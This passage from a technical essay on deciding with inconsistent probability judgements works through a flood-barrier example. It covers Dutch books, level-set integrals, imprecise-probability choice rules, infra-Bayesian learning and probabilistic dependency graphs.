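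The most damaging mistake is to enter the wrong logical relation, because the repair then creates an error where there was none. Suppose the insurer's 0.5 was for a dry season, and somebody recorded it as "no flood". A season can be wet without a flood, so the two judgements leave 0.2 for that third possibility and don't conflict. The correct probability of a flood is 0.3, and the planner shouldn't build, but the repair raises it to 0.40, so the planner builds. The accuracy guarantee also fails in a wet season without a flood, because its proof covered only the worlds on the list. Both "flood" and "dry season" are false in that case, and the repair raises the Brier penalty from 0.34 to 0.52.

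A gap too large for ordinary error suggests that the assumed relation between the judgements is wrong. If the planner's two judgements should total 1, and each has an independent typical error of 0.05, their total should have a typical error of about 0.07. A total of 0.8 is off by 0.2, nearly three times as much. It also suggests a wrong relation if both sources stand by their numbers when asked again.

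### Checking the evidence and then the choice

All three failures are easier to prevent than to detect afterwards, so the planner should go back to the evidence before running any repair. The linear program that tests for conflict also identifies the judgements involved, so the planner need only review those. For each one, the planner can ask exactly what event it describes, where the number came from, and whether another judgement rests on the same source. Sometimes the answers remove the conflict. If they don't, they still provide better grounds for the weights.

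The next step is to run several defensible repairs and see whether the choice changes. If the barrier cost 3.2, every repair in the first table that gives a single number would lead the planner to build it, and at 4.5 none of them would. In either case the planner could act without deciding which repair is best. At 3.9 the choice depends on the repair, so the planner should ask whether the evidence for the 0.3 is clearly more than 1.22 times as reliable as the evidence for the 0.5. If the 0.3 came from long river records and the 0.5 from a guess, it easily would be, and the planner should not build. If both were guesses made on different days, the evidence for the 0.3 would not pass that test.

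Nau developed a method that builds this check into the repair. The planner gives each judgement a confidence between 0 and 1, and the method ranks the options by how far the judgements would have to change for each option to be best. With full confidence in both of the planner's numbers, the distance is 0.17 for building and 0.22 for not building. Halving the confidence in the 0.5 changes the distances to 0.129 and 0.118, so not building ranks slightly higher. The narrow lead shows that the choice depends on the confidence weights, which a single repaired probability would hide. If the evidence doesn't favour any set of weights, the planner can keep the whole range of probabilities and choose without a repair.

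## Choosing without repairing the judgements

A planner may have to decide before the wet season without good grounds for any particular repair. The planner can calculate expected values directly from the incoherent credences. The planner can also loosen the judgements until some probability distributions fit them, keep all of those distributions, and choose using a decision rule designed for sets of distributions.

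### Two prices for one ticket

The philosopher Alexander Pruss describes an agent with a credence of 0.6 in a proposition p and also 0.6 in not-p. Someone offers the agent a ticket for $5.50 that pays $10 if p is true. If the agent prices the ticket by itself, it is worth 0.6 × 10 = $6, and the agent buys it. The agent could instead list the net payoffs, a gain of $4.50 if p is true and a loss of $5.50 if it isn't, and add them up:

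0.6 × 4.50 + 0.6 × (−5.50) = −0.60.

Now the agent declines. An agent who prices tickets separately would also buy the matching ticket on not-p, paying $11 in total to get $10 back, while an agent who sums net payoffs buys neither.

The methods differ because the second also applies both credences to the $5.50 in hand. This values the $5.50 at 0.6 × 5.50 + 0.6 × 5.50 = $6.60, which is more than the value of the ticket.

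Each method gives strange answers in some cases. Pettigrew (2018), in *On the Expected Utility Objection to the Dutch Book Argument for Probabilism*, imagines someone with a credence of 0.99 in a proposition and 0.99 in its negation. If this person prices the ticket alone, they must pay £98 for a ticket that pays £100, risking £98 to gain £2 on a proposition that seems no likelier than its negation. Summing net payoffs caps the price at £50, which is more sensible. But Pettigrew also imagines Dima and Esther, who both have credence 0 in a dry day. Dima's credence in rain is 0.01 and Esther's is 0.99. If they sum net payoffs, the possible loss on a dry day gets no weight, so both should pay almost £100 for a £100 ticket on rain, though surely Dima may refuse.

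Pettigrew suggests that an incoherent agent may use either method. This revives the Dutch book argument in a weaker form, because such an agent is then permitted, though not required, to accept a sure loss.

### Which agents escape a Dutch book

Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, worked out who is safe when agents sum net payoffs. Let b be the agent's credences. A ticket on A at price q is fair if b(A)(1 − q) − b(not-A)q = 0, so the fair price is

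q(A) = b(A) / (b(A) + b(not-A)).

The agent avoids a sure loss exactly when these fair prices, taken over all the propositions, form a probability distribution. The planner who gives 0.3 to a flood and 0.5 to no flood has fair prices of 0.375 and 0.625, which sum to 1, so the planner is safe. Someone who gives 1/3 to each of three exclusive outcomes and 1/2 to each pair of them is still open to a sure loss, because their fair price is 2/5 for a single outcome and 3/5 for a pair. Tickets on two single outcomes then cost 4/5 together, while a ticket on the pair has the same payout and costs 3/5.

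An agent whose credences are nearly coherent can still be exploited. Credences of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.601 in three exclusive outcomes add up to 1.001, and if the agent's credences in each outcome and its negation add up to exactly 1, a bettor can exploit the extra 0.001. But Wroński and Godziszewski construct an agent whose fair prices are perfectly coherent even though it has a credence of −3 in a certain truth, so escaping a Dutch book is weak evidence that credences are reasonable.

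Pruss's further work suggests that any agent who escapes in this way decides exactly as some coherent agent would. The planner, for example, doesn't build, because building costs 3.12 by this method and not building costs 3. Normalising the credences would lead to the same decision, so the method in effect makes a repair that the planner never chose.

Pruss (2019), in *Expected utility and inconsistent credences*, proposes a calculation that is not a repair in disguise. The agent works through levels of payoff instead of separate outcomes. In the version that Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, later favours, the agent counts the lowest payoff as certain and adds each step up, weighted by the credence in getting past the level below. If the possible payoffs are y_1 < y_2 < … < y_m, the value is

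y_1 + (y_2 − y_1) c(payoff > y_1) + … + (y_m − y_(m−1)) c(payoff > y_(m−1)).

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.01 in heads and 0.01 in tails, but is certain that the coin will land one way or the other. A bet pays $99 on heads and $101 on tails. If the agent multiplies each outcome's payoff by its credence in that outcome and adds the results, the bet is worth 0.01 × 99 + 0.01 × 101 = $2. If the agent calculates by payoff levels, it counts the $99 it is certain to receive in full and multiplies only the extra $2 by its credence in tails, so the bet is worth 99 + 0.01 × 2 = $99.02.

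The level method never ranks a bet above one that pays more in every world, provided that the credences are *monotone*. This means that impossible propositions have credence 0, certain ones have credence 1, and no proposition has a higher credence than anything it entails. The planner's credences pass if the planner is also certain that the river will either flood or not. Pruss compares five procedures:

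| Method | How the agent judges a new bet | Dutch books |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing each ticket alone | By itself | Possible against all incoherent credences |
| Summing payoffs over outcomes | By itself | Conjectured for some monotone incoherent credences |
| Summing payoffs over outcomes | Together with bets already held | Conjectured for all incoherent credences |
| Levels | By itself | Unknown |
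| Levels | Together with bets already held | None if the credences are monotone |

The planner's case illustrates the third row, in which outcomes with the same payoff count as one. Suppose the planner holds bets that pay 1.1 in a flood and 1.2 otherwise, and values them at 0.3 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.93. A bettor offers a further bet that loses 0.1 in a flood and 0.2 otherwise. With it, the planner would have 1 in either case. The two outcomes would then count as a single certain outcome worth 1, which is more than 0.93, so the planner accepts the further bet even though it loses whether or not there is a flood.

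Level set integrals can also lead to a worse result over a sequence of choices. *A problem for Level Set Integrals* (Pruss 2020) describes an agent with a credence of 1/4 in heads and 1/4 in tails. Offered either a sure $1 or a bet that pays $3 on heads, the agent takes the $1, because the bet is worth only $0.75 to them. The agent does the same when offered a sure $1 or a bet that pays $3 on tails, and ends up with $2. Taking both bets would have paid $3 whichever way the coin landed.

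An agent who knows that both choices are coming can avoid this by valuing the four possible plans and picking the best. Pruss compares this to a chess player who gives up a knight to take a rook on the next move. An agent who doesn't know what is coming can't plan this way, but a coherent agent doesn't need to when the payoffs simply add together and the later offers don't depend on the earlier choices.

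### When the description decides the choice

Summing payoffs has a worse defect for a planner with a real decision. Suppose the planner divides "no flood" into "a dry season" and "a wet season without a flood", and gives each a credence of 0.2. The barrier decision then looks like this:

| Cases | Cost of building | Cost of not building | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood 0.3, no flood 0.5 | 0.8 × 3.9 = 3.12 | 3 | Do not build |
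| Flood 0.3, dry 0.2, wet without a flood 0.2 | 0.7 × 3.9 = 2.73 | 3 | Build |

With three cases, the planner acts as if the probability of a flood were 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Yet each option costs the same in a dry season as in a wet season without a flood.

This can happen even if the credences that seem relevant are coherent. In Pettigrew's example, Cináed gives rain 0.6 and no rain 0.4, but he gives 0.2 to each of "rain with wind" and "rain without wind", and 0.3 to each of the two cases without rain. He must spend £4 on a ticket that pays £10 if it wins, and he can bet on either rain or no rain. If he calculates with just rain and no rain, the rain ticket has an expected profit of £2 and the other has an expected profit of £0. If he calculates with the four cases, these values are reversed.

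Wroński and Godziszewski would use the two-case version, because only winning and losing matter to someone considering a bet, though they admit this is debatable. Hedden answers that credences which lead to two incompatible choices are irrational, and that they are at fault rather than the rule. Hedden may be right, but the planner already knew the credences were faulty and still has to decide about the barrier.

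Pruss's more practical suggestion is to use the fewest cases that give every option a fixed payoff in each case. For the barrier, those are "flood" and "no flood", so the planner doesn't build. But suppose the planner could also buy a pump whose running cost depends on whether the season is wet. Comparing all three options requires three cases, and the planner switches to building, even if the pump is so expensive that nobody would buy it.

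The level method doesn't depend on how finely the planner divides the cases, but it does depend on how the planner measures payoffs. *Do inconsistent credences lead to Dutch Books?* (Pruss 2019) gives the original form, in which the agent counts gains up from zero and losses down from zero. Not building is then worth −10 × 0.3 = −3, which is better than −3.9, so the planner doesn't build. In the later form, the agent counts up from the worst payoff, so not building is worth −10 + 10 × 0.5 = −5, and the planner builds. The first calculation uses only the credence in a flood and the second uses only the credence in no flood, so the planner still has to choose a formula to settle the conflict between the judgements.

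Even the original form leads to building if the planner starts with a budget of 10 and counts what is left. Building leaves 6.1, and not building is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5. A reader commenting on Pruss's *Previsions for inconsistent credences and arguments for probabilism* (2019) points out that adding the same amount to every payoff can change preferences in this way. Pruss replies that this is not so surprising in an agent who dislikes risk. But this planner has only changed how the payoffs are counted, not their attitude to risk.

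### An optimiser that repackages its bets

An agent that can choose how to package its own bets doesn't need a bettor to exploit it. Suppose a program has the planner's credences and prices every item separately. It sells n flood tickets and n no-flood tickets and puts n aside to cover them. Exactly one kind of ticket will pay, so the program will owe exactly n, and the whole arrangement is worth nothing in either world. But the program values the money at n and the debts at 0.3n + 0.5n = 0.8n, so it calculates a gain of

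n − 0.8n = 0.2n.

This has no upper limit as n grows. A program that searches for the plan with the highest expected value will therefore prefer repackaging tickets to doing anything useful about the river. If there is a fee of 0.05 for each pair of tickets, the program still calculates a gain of 0.15 per pair but is certain to lose 0.05. If the credences added up to more than 1, the program would instead buy the tickets with borrowed money.

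Capping n limits the damage, but the program will then trade up to the cap. A better safeguard is to make the program add up its payoffs in each world before applying any credences. The debts and the money then cancel, and the gain disappears. The program's designer must also fix the list of cases beforehand. A program that can redraw the list could value the same certain payment at 1, 0.8 or 0.7, depending on whether it treats the payment as one case, two or three.

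### Keeping a set of probabilities

All the rules so far treat the planner's numbers as exact. If the planner treats them as rough instead, each number becomes a range, and some probability of a flood may fall within both ranges.

| Widening on each side | Flood judgement | No-flood judgement, as a probability of a flood | Probabilities that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.5 | None |
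| 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.35 to 0.45 |

If the planner widens the judgements into ranges just enough to stop them contradicting one another, only one number fits them all, and using it amounts to repairing the judgements. To be left with a real range, the planner has to widen them further, which means doubting them more than the conflict requires.

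Walley developed the standard theory of such ranges, which treats the lower bound as the agent's highest buying price and the upper bound as the agent's lowest selling price. The bounds *avoid sure loss* if no combination of trades at these prices loses money in every world. In Nau's matching version of the Dutch book theorem, bounds avoid sure loss exactly when at least one probability distribution satisfies them all.

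Bounds can avoid sure loss and still be looser than they need to be. With a widening of 0.15, the planner will pay only 0.15 for a flood ticket but will sell a no-flood ticket at 0.65. That sale gains 0.65 if the river floods and loses 0.35 if it doesn't. Buying a flood ticket for 0.35 has the same payoffs, so the planner is already committed to paying that much. Walley's *natural extension* finds all such commitments by calculating, for any bet, the lowest and highest expected values across the distributions that satisfy the bounds. Here the expected cost of not building is between 3.5 and 4.5.

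Nau's method ranks options by confidence, so the agent doesn't have to choose a single way to widen the judgements. The confidence c in a lower bound is the share of a betting budget that the agent will risk at a price equal to that bound. For example, an agent might risk the whole budget at 0.55, four fifths at 0.6 and half at 0.65. An exact probability counts as two lower bounds, one on the event and one on its complement.

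To loosen the judgements, the agent charges the bettor an entry fee, measured as a share of the same budget. A probability distribution π becomes acceptable once the fee is at least as large as the most a bettor who believed π could expect to win. From a lower bound l on an event A, that bettor could expect to win

(c / l) × (l − π(A)) if π(A) is below l, and nothing otherwise.

The planner's earlier distances of 0.17 for building and 0.22 for not building are fees of this kind. At a fee of 0.17, a flood probability of 0.417 becomes acceptable, and at 0.22 the set of acceptable probabilities extends to 0.39. If several options remain at a reasonable fee, Nau offers no formula for choosing among them, because forcing a single answer from indeterminate beliefs would be arbitrary. The agent can look for more information or consider consequences that the analysis left out.

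### Three rules for choosing with a set

Other theorists do offer rules. To see how these rules differ, suppose the planner keeps the range from 0.35 to 0.45 and has a third option, sandbags, which cost 2.4 and reduce flood damage to 4.

| Average cost if the probability of a flood is | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Do not build | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Sandbags | 3.8 | 3.96 | 4.2 |

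*Worst-case choice* compares the highest average cost of each option across the set. These are 3.9, 4.5 and 4.2, so the planner builds. (A planner who compared the lowest costs would do nothing, and some optimisers that minimise inconsistency are optimistic in a similar way.)

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed *E-admissibility*, which permits an option only if it is best under at least one distribution in the set. Building is best at probabilities above 0.39 and doing nothing is best below that, so both pass. Sandbags fail because they are cheaper than building only below 0.375 and cheaper than doing nothing only above 0.40. Levi adds further conditions that depend on the agent's values.

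*Maximality*, which Walley favoured, rules out an option only if some single alternative is better under every distribution in the set. All three options pass, including the sandbags. However, the planner could draw lots, with a 0.6 chance of building. That would cost 2.34 + 4p on average, where p is the probability of a flood, while the sandbags cost 2.4 + 4p. If the planner can choose at random, maximality rules out the sandbags as well.

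Only the worst-case rule settles the original choice between building and not building, but its answer depends heavily on the width of the range. With a widening of 0.15, the planner would pay up to 4.5 for a barrier. With a widening of 0.3, the probability of a flood could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, and the planner would pay up to 6. The wider range extends to lower probabilities as well as higher ones, but only the highest affects the price. This caution may suit an office that couldn't survive a flood, but the example already counts the flood's full cost as 10.

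### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule for sets is acceptable, at least for a perfectly rational agent. Suppose the agent's credence in a proposition H is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone offers two bets, one straight after the other:

| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

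The agent knows that both bets are coming and that their opinion about H won't change in between. Accepting both brings in $5 for certain, so it makes no sense to reject both. An agent with a single credence in H never rejects both, because bet A is attractive below 0.6 and bet B is attractive above 0.4. But with the range from 0.1 to 0.8, Levi's and Walley's rules make each bet optional and so allow the agent to reject both.

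Elga considers several ways to strengthen the rules. The agent could bet by the midpoint of the range, 0.45, and value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. But if the evidence is too vague to support a precise credence, it seems odd for it to support such a precise price. Alternatively, rejecting bet A could narrow the agent's range to 0.6 to 0.8, and the agent would then accept bet B. By the same reasoning, choosing to wear a rain poncho would make someone more confident of rain, although the choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

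The agent could also reject bet A while planning to accept bet B. Elga replies with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. If Sally has rejected bet A, then bet B offers her the same thing it would have offered if bet A had never existed. The two situations don't differ in anything she cares about, so she can't be rationally required to accept bet B in one but free to reject it in the other. Elga makes the same objection to judging whole sequences of actions instead of single ones.

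Levi accepts the conclusion that Elga finds absurd. For Levi, an agent with no determinate probability need not use the same distribution for two decisions. Elga admits to having no further argument on this point, and asks readers to picture someone who cares only about money turning down a guaranteed $5. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, replies that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credences are a form of vagueness.

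Sarah Moss's reply, as Lennertz (2022) presents it, relies on an analogy with moral dilemmas. An agent with an imprecise credence can identify with one precise credence and act on it, even though the imprecise credence doesn't require that number. An agent who keeps identifying with the same number will accept at least one of Elga's bets. To reject both, the agent would have to switch from a number of at least 0.6 to one of at most 0.4. However, Lennertz objects that under any rule that makes agents always act on the same number, their credence hardly seems imprecise. If Moss's agents may switch, they can still lose the $5, and would have to explain it as a change of mind.

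Elga also lists worst-case rules among those that can let an agent reject both bets. This is true if the agent considers each bet alone, because across the range bet A has a worst expected value of −$5 and bet B has one of −$7.50. But Elga's agent knows that bet B will be offered after bet A. If the agent already holds bet A, adding bet B replaces a worst expected value of −$5 with a certain gain of $5, so the agent will accept bet B. The agent foresees this and therefore accepts bet A too.

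Sally's case is no objection here, because an agent who already holds bet A faces different total payoffs from someone offered only bet B, and doesn't need to stick to a plan for its own sake. The argument therefore seems much stronger against Levi's and Walley's rules than against worst-case choice with foresight. In practice, a planning office should decide on related projects together, because an option that looks too risky alone may offset the risk of another.

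### Infra-Bayesianism

A planner who makes worst-case choices with a fixed range doesn't learn from later seasons. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, combines worst-case choice with learning. An ordinary Bayesian learner has a list of hypotheses, each of which gives an exact probability to every observation, and the usual guarantees depend on the assumption that one of the hypotheses is true. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) consider this assumption unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, which is far more complex than the agent.

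Their hypotheses only partly describe the world. For each action, a hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. Any distribution in the set may apply, and a different one may apply each time, depending on what the agent has done. A household robot, for example, could have fairly exact probabilities for how objects move but only a set of distributions for what people will do.

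Under a hypothesis M, the value of an action is its worst expected reward over the set. Let V(M) be the value of the best action. The agent's *regret* over T rounds is

T × V(M) − the agent's total expected reward,

calculated for the environment allowed by M that makes it largest. An agent learns successfully if its regret grows more slowly than T, whichever hypothesis on the list is true, because its average shortfall then shrinks towards zero.

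Suppose the planner faces the same barrier decision every season. One hypothesis is that the chance of a flood always lies between 0.2 and 0.5, and another is that it always lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The planner can guarantee an average cost of 3.9 by building if the first is true, and 3 by not building if the second is true. Whenever the second is true, the first is too, but a planner with low regret on both must still eventually get the average cost down to about 3, the lower of the two guarantees.

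To learn this way, the agent must be able to tell when a hypothesis fits its current estimate. Appel and Kosoy measure the fit with a distance that depends on direction. An estimate of 0.22 to 0.28 fits the hypothesis "0.2 to 0.3" perfectly because the whole estimate lies within that range, but an estimate of 0.2 to 0.3 would not perfectly fit the hypothesis "0.22 to 0.28". The agent then chooses actions that either earn nearly as much as the fitting hypotheses imply or help to rule some of them out.

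Kosoy proved upper and lower bounds on regret for a simpler class of repeated choices in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to a much wider class. Their upper and lower bounds don't meet, but they are close enough to determine for which lists of hypotheses regret can grow like a power of T smaller than T itself. For an agent that repeatedly works through episodes of H steps, with S possible states and A possible actions, they prove that regret over T episodes is at most about

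H √(S³AT),

leaving out logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound for this problem grew like T^(2/3). With the new one, four times as many episodes are enough to halve the bound on the average shortfall, where the old one needed eight times as many.

These results cover only how much experience an agent needs, and computation is a separate problem. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not efficient, and they left open whether an efficient one could match its √T growth. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) is about computation in the simpler problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents do better in the worst case than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards.

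A hypothesis must contain at least one distribution, so the planner can't enter 0.3 for a flood and 0.5 for no flood as a single hypothesis. The planner could enter flood probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5 as rival hypotheses and use what happens each season to choose between them. But if the true chance is 0.4, both are false and the guarantee doesn't apply. The range from 0.35 to 0.45 would then be true. If that range is the only hypothesis and there is only one season to plan for, the planner can't learn anything in time to use it, and worst-case choice leads to building the barrier.

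## Optimisers that choose by minimising inconsistency

The methods so far keep the conflict among the planner's judgements separate from the choice about the barrier. An optimiser can instead put the judgements, the goal and the possible acts into one model, measure the conflict that each act would leave, and choose the act that leaves the least. This can go wrong because the optimiser can also reduce the conflict by assigning a high probability to a good outcome.

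### Judgements as arrows on a graph

*Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (Richardson and Halpern, 2020) introduced a model that can hold conflicting judgements. A *probabilistic dependency graph* (PDG) has variables, such as the weather (storm or calm) and the river (flood or no flood), connected by arrows. An arrow from the weather to the river has a table giving the probability of a flood in each kind of weather. A judgement that depends on nothing else, such as the planner's 0.3 for a flood, goes on an arrow from a dummy variable with only one value. Each arrow also has a number β, the modeller's confidence in its table.

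In a PDG, several arrows can point at the same variable and give it conflicting probabilities, whereas a Bayesian network gives each variable a single table and so always describes exactly one distribution. Richardson and Halpern give the example of Grok, a traveller who thinks that guns are illegal in a district with probability 0.95 and that "floomps" are illegal with probability 0.1. Grok then decides that "floomp" is probably another word for gun, and so gives probability 0.92 to the two having the same legal status. Combined with the judgement about floomps, this implies that guns are illegal with probability 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.164, far from 0.95.

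Grok can add an arrow to a PDG and delete it later, whereas a Bayesian network would force Grok to give something up at once. If the conflict came from two meanings of "gun", an immediate repair would have overwritten sound judgements, and Grok would have done better to spend the time looking up the law. Richardson (2024), in *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency*, adds that two sources can confirm each other only if they could also have disagreed.

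### Scoring a compromise

To measure the conflict in a PDG, take a candidate distribution μ over all the variables and see how far it is from each table. The measure of distance is *relative entropy*, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a distribution p over the same outcomes,

D(μ ‖ p) = Σ μ(w) ln(μ(w) / p(w)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes w that μ treats as possible. Relative entropy is zero if the distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if μ allows an outcome that p rules out. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. The order matters slightly: from 0.3 to 0.5 the figure is 0.082, and from 0.5 to 0.3 it is 0.087.

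The score of μ adds up these distances, weighted by confidence:

Inc(μ) = β_1 D(μ ‖ p_1) + … + β_n D(μ ‖ p_n).

For a conditional table, the distance is an average over the conditions, weighted by each condition's probability under μ. The *inconsistency* of the graph is the lowest score any μ can reach.

Suppose the planner has two reports on the river, one putting the probability of a flood at 0.3 and the other at 0.5, each with confidence 1. The geometric averages of the reports are √(0.3 × 0.5) = 0.3873 for a flood and √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.5916 for no flood. They add up to Z = 0.9789. Dividing both by Z gives a distribution g with a flood probability of 0.396, and rearranging the logarithms gives

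D(μ ‖ p_1) + D(μ ‖ p_2) = 2D(μ ‖ g) − 2 ln Z.

The first term on the right is zero when μ = g, so g is the best compromise and the inconsistency is −2 ln 0.9789 = 0.043 nats. Averaging the log-odds also gives g. Replacing the contradictory judgements with g would guarantee the planner a gain of 0.043 nats in logarithmic score.

The program ignores a table given zero confidence and must exactly match one given infinite confidence. For confidences in between, only their relative sizes affect the compromise, according to Richardson's *Loss as the Inconsistency of a Probabilistic Dependency Graph* (2022). Richardson also proves that adding a judgement, or raising the confidence in one, never lowers the inconsistency.

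Sometimes several distributions fit the tables equally well. If the planner has a probability for the east river, one for the west river and nothing connecting them, many joint distributions fit perfectly. PDGs have a second score for such cases, based on the structure of the arrows, and here it would favour treating the rivers as independent. The planner needs only the first score to decide about the barrier.

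Many of the quantities that engineers minimise when they train models are inconsistencies of this kind. If a report gives a flood a probability of 0.3 and the planner then sees the river flood, the inconsistency is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. This is the usual measure of surprise at an event, and programs that learn to generate text or images commonly minimise its average over their data. Richardson argues from a range of such cases that inconsistency could serve as a universal objective. The designer would then choose a model of the situation instead of choosing a loss function directly.

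### Local Inconsistency Resolution

Richardson, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *Local Inconsistency Resolution*, turn this idea into a procedure for changing the tables. It repeats three steps:

1. Choose what to attend to. The program gives each arrow a weight, and an arrow with weight zero drops out of the calculation.
2. Choose what may change. Each adjustable number in the tables gets a degree of control, from zero (fixed) to infinite (free to move all the way to its best value).
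3. Follow the gradient. The program finds the best compromise for the arrows it attends to, works out how the inconsistency would respond to a small change in each number, and moves each number downhill in proportion to its control.

For a report that gives a flood probability q with confidence 1, the slope in the third step is (q − μ)/(q(1 − q)), where μ is the compromise. The slope is −0.455 for the report of 0.3 and 0.417 for the report of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the reports move to 0.346 and 0.458, and the inconsistency falls from 0.043 to 0.013.

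The second step can determine whether the planner builds. If the 0.5 was a guess and only that number may change, it falls to 0.3 and the planner doesn't build. If only the 0.3 may change, it rises to 0.5 and the planner builds. The inconsistency ends at zero in both cases, so the final score is no evidence that the program changed the right number.

Richardson, Samiei and colleagues show that many existing algorithms are special cases of this approach. For an image classifier with one picture and its label, changing the classifier's parameters to reduce the inconsistency is ordinary training, and changing the label is prediction. Changing the picture produces an *adversarial example*, an image altered until the classifier gives it the wanted label. The approach also led to a new training objective for generative flow networks, which learn to draw samples in proportion to a reward. Compared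 with the standard objective, it lowered the final error from 1.74 to 1.23 in one of four test environments and made almost no difference in the other three.

One test of the general procedure used four random graphs with four to seven variables, three to six arrows and random tables. Several arrows pointed at the same variables so that they would conflict. The starting inconsistencies ranged from 0.145 to 0.210 nats. The program ran for 20 rounds on each graph with three ways of directing its attention.

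| Arrows attended to in each round | Average inconsistency removed | Average change in the best compromise |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 99.23% | 0.391 |
| A random half | 72.19% | 0.263 |
| Those touching one random variable | 99.37% | 0.319 |

The last column gives the *total variation distance*, the largest change in the probability of any event. Attending to one variable's arrows at a time removed as much conflict as attending to everything, and changed the compromise less. That is encouraging for programs that can't examine a whole model at once.

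But the changes are large for conflicts of this size. On average, some event's probability moved by 39 percentage points when the program attended to everything. Part of that may be because the graphs contained only conditional judgements, which can leave several joint distributions equally good. Richardson, Samiei and colleagues measured the change because, as they point out, a program could also remove every conflict by deleting its beliefs or making them uniform. The random graphs contained no acts or goals, so these results can't show whether the procedure leads to good decisions.

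### Adding a goal

Richardson, Samiei and colleagues model decisions with a graph whose variables are the act, the state of the world, the outcome and its utility. In the barrier example, the act is to build or not, the state is whether the river floods, and the utility is minus the cost. The arrows carry a belief about the state, a table of what each act leads to in each state, and the utility of each outcome. Nothing in the graph yet makes a high utility preferable to a low one.

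That preference enters as a *soft constraint*. A hard constraint rules outcomes out, whereas a soft one gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and an outcome with a lower number conflicts more with the rest of the graph. Here the number for an outcome with utility u is k × e^u, where k is a constant. With k = 1, an outcome that costs nothing gets 1, one with only the barrier's cost of 3.9 gets 0.02, and an unprotected flood gets 0.00005. The constraint takes minus the logarithm of this number, averages it over μ, multiplies the average by a weight w, and adds the result to the score. When k = 1 and utility is minus the cost, the amount added is w times the expected cost.

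The program now fixes each act in turn, measures the inconsistency of the whole graph, and picks the act that gives the lowest inconsistency. Richardson, Samiei and colleagues compare the constraint to an inner voice called "Faith", which refuses to believe in bad outcomes. Their Proposition 7 describes two extremes.

If the confidence in the belief about the state is infinite and w is finite, μ must match the belief exactly. The only part of the score that depends on the act is then w times the expected cost, so the program minimises expected cost, which is ordinary expected-utility maximisation.

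If the confidence in the belief is finite and w grows without limit, the program picks the act with the best possible outcome. Not building could cost nothing, and building always costs 3.9, so the planner doesn't build. The probability of a flood doesn't affect this choice unless the belief gives a dry outcome zero probability.

### The rule between the extremes

Any real setting of the weights lies between these cases. Let p(s) be the belief about the state, β the confidence in it, and C(s, a) the cost of act a in state s. The score of a is the lowest value, over all μ, of

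β Σ μ(s) ln(μ(s)/p(s)) + w Σ μ(s) C(s, a).

Moving the cost inside the logarithm gives

β Σ μ(s) ln[ μ(s) / (p(s) e^(−wC(s, a)/β)) ].

The denominators add up to Z_a = Σ p(s) e^(−wC(s, a)/β). Dividing each by Z_a turns them into a distribution ν_a, and the whole expression becomes β D(μ ‖ ν_a) − β ln Z_a. It is lowest when μ = ν_a, so

score(a) = −β ln Σ p(s) e^(−wC(s, a)/β).

The program evaluates the act using the belief distribution ν_a, which starts from p and lowers the probability of every state in which the act would have a high loss. One line of the published proof omits the factor β, but the later lines restore it.

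The two reports behave like a single belief of 0.396 with confidence 2, plus the 0.043 of conflict between them. The scores are therefore

build: 0.043 + 3.9w

do not build: 0.043 − 2 ln(0.396 e^(−5w) + 0.604).

| Weight w on the constraint | Score for building | Score for not building | Flood probability used for not building | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0621 | 0.0623 | 0.390 | Build |
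| 0.05 | 0.2376 | 0.2258 | 0.338 | Do not build |
| 0.2 | 0.8226 | 0.6183 | 0.194 | Do not build |
| 1 | 3.9426 | 1.0410 | 0.004 | Do not build |

With a weight near zero, the program builds, as it should if the probability of a flood is 0.396. It switches to not building at a weight of about 0.0095. At a weight of 0.2, the inconsistency is 0.618 for not building and 0.823 for building, so the program doesn't build.

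If the program had kept the flood probability at 0.396 when the weight was 0.2, not building would have scored 0.834 and lost to building. Lowering the probability to 0.194 raises the conflict with the two reports from 0.043 to 0.230, but it cuts the contribution of the expected cost from 0.791 to 0.388, so the total score falls. When the program evaluates building, changing the probability would not lower the score, because the barrier costs the same in every state. The program therefore uses a different flood probability for each act, although the barrier does not affect the weather.

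The bias isn't small, although the close call at 3.9 makes the program look more sensitive than it would be at other prices. With the weight at 0.2, the program treats not building as a certain cost of 2.88, when the average cost is 3.96. It would therefore reject a barrier priced at 3, which any planner who put the chance of a flood at 0.396 should buy. Its score for not building also can't rise above 1.05, however expensive a flood becomes, because it can always move its belief to "no flood", which gives that score. Once the weight exceeds about 0.26, the program won't build, however much damage a flood would do.

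The rule is equivalent to maximising the average of e^(wu/β), so the program is risk-seeking. Adding the same amount to every cost doesn't affect its choice, which avoids the problem with Pruss's level method, but changing the unit of cost can. Suppose the weight is 0.005 and the planner rewrites the costs in a unit ten times smaller, so the barrier costs 39 and a flood costs 100. This has the same effect as raising the weight to 0.05, and the program stops building the barrier. An expected-cost calculation would give the same answer in either unit.

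### Changing the act, the goal or the belief

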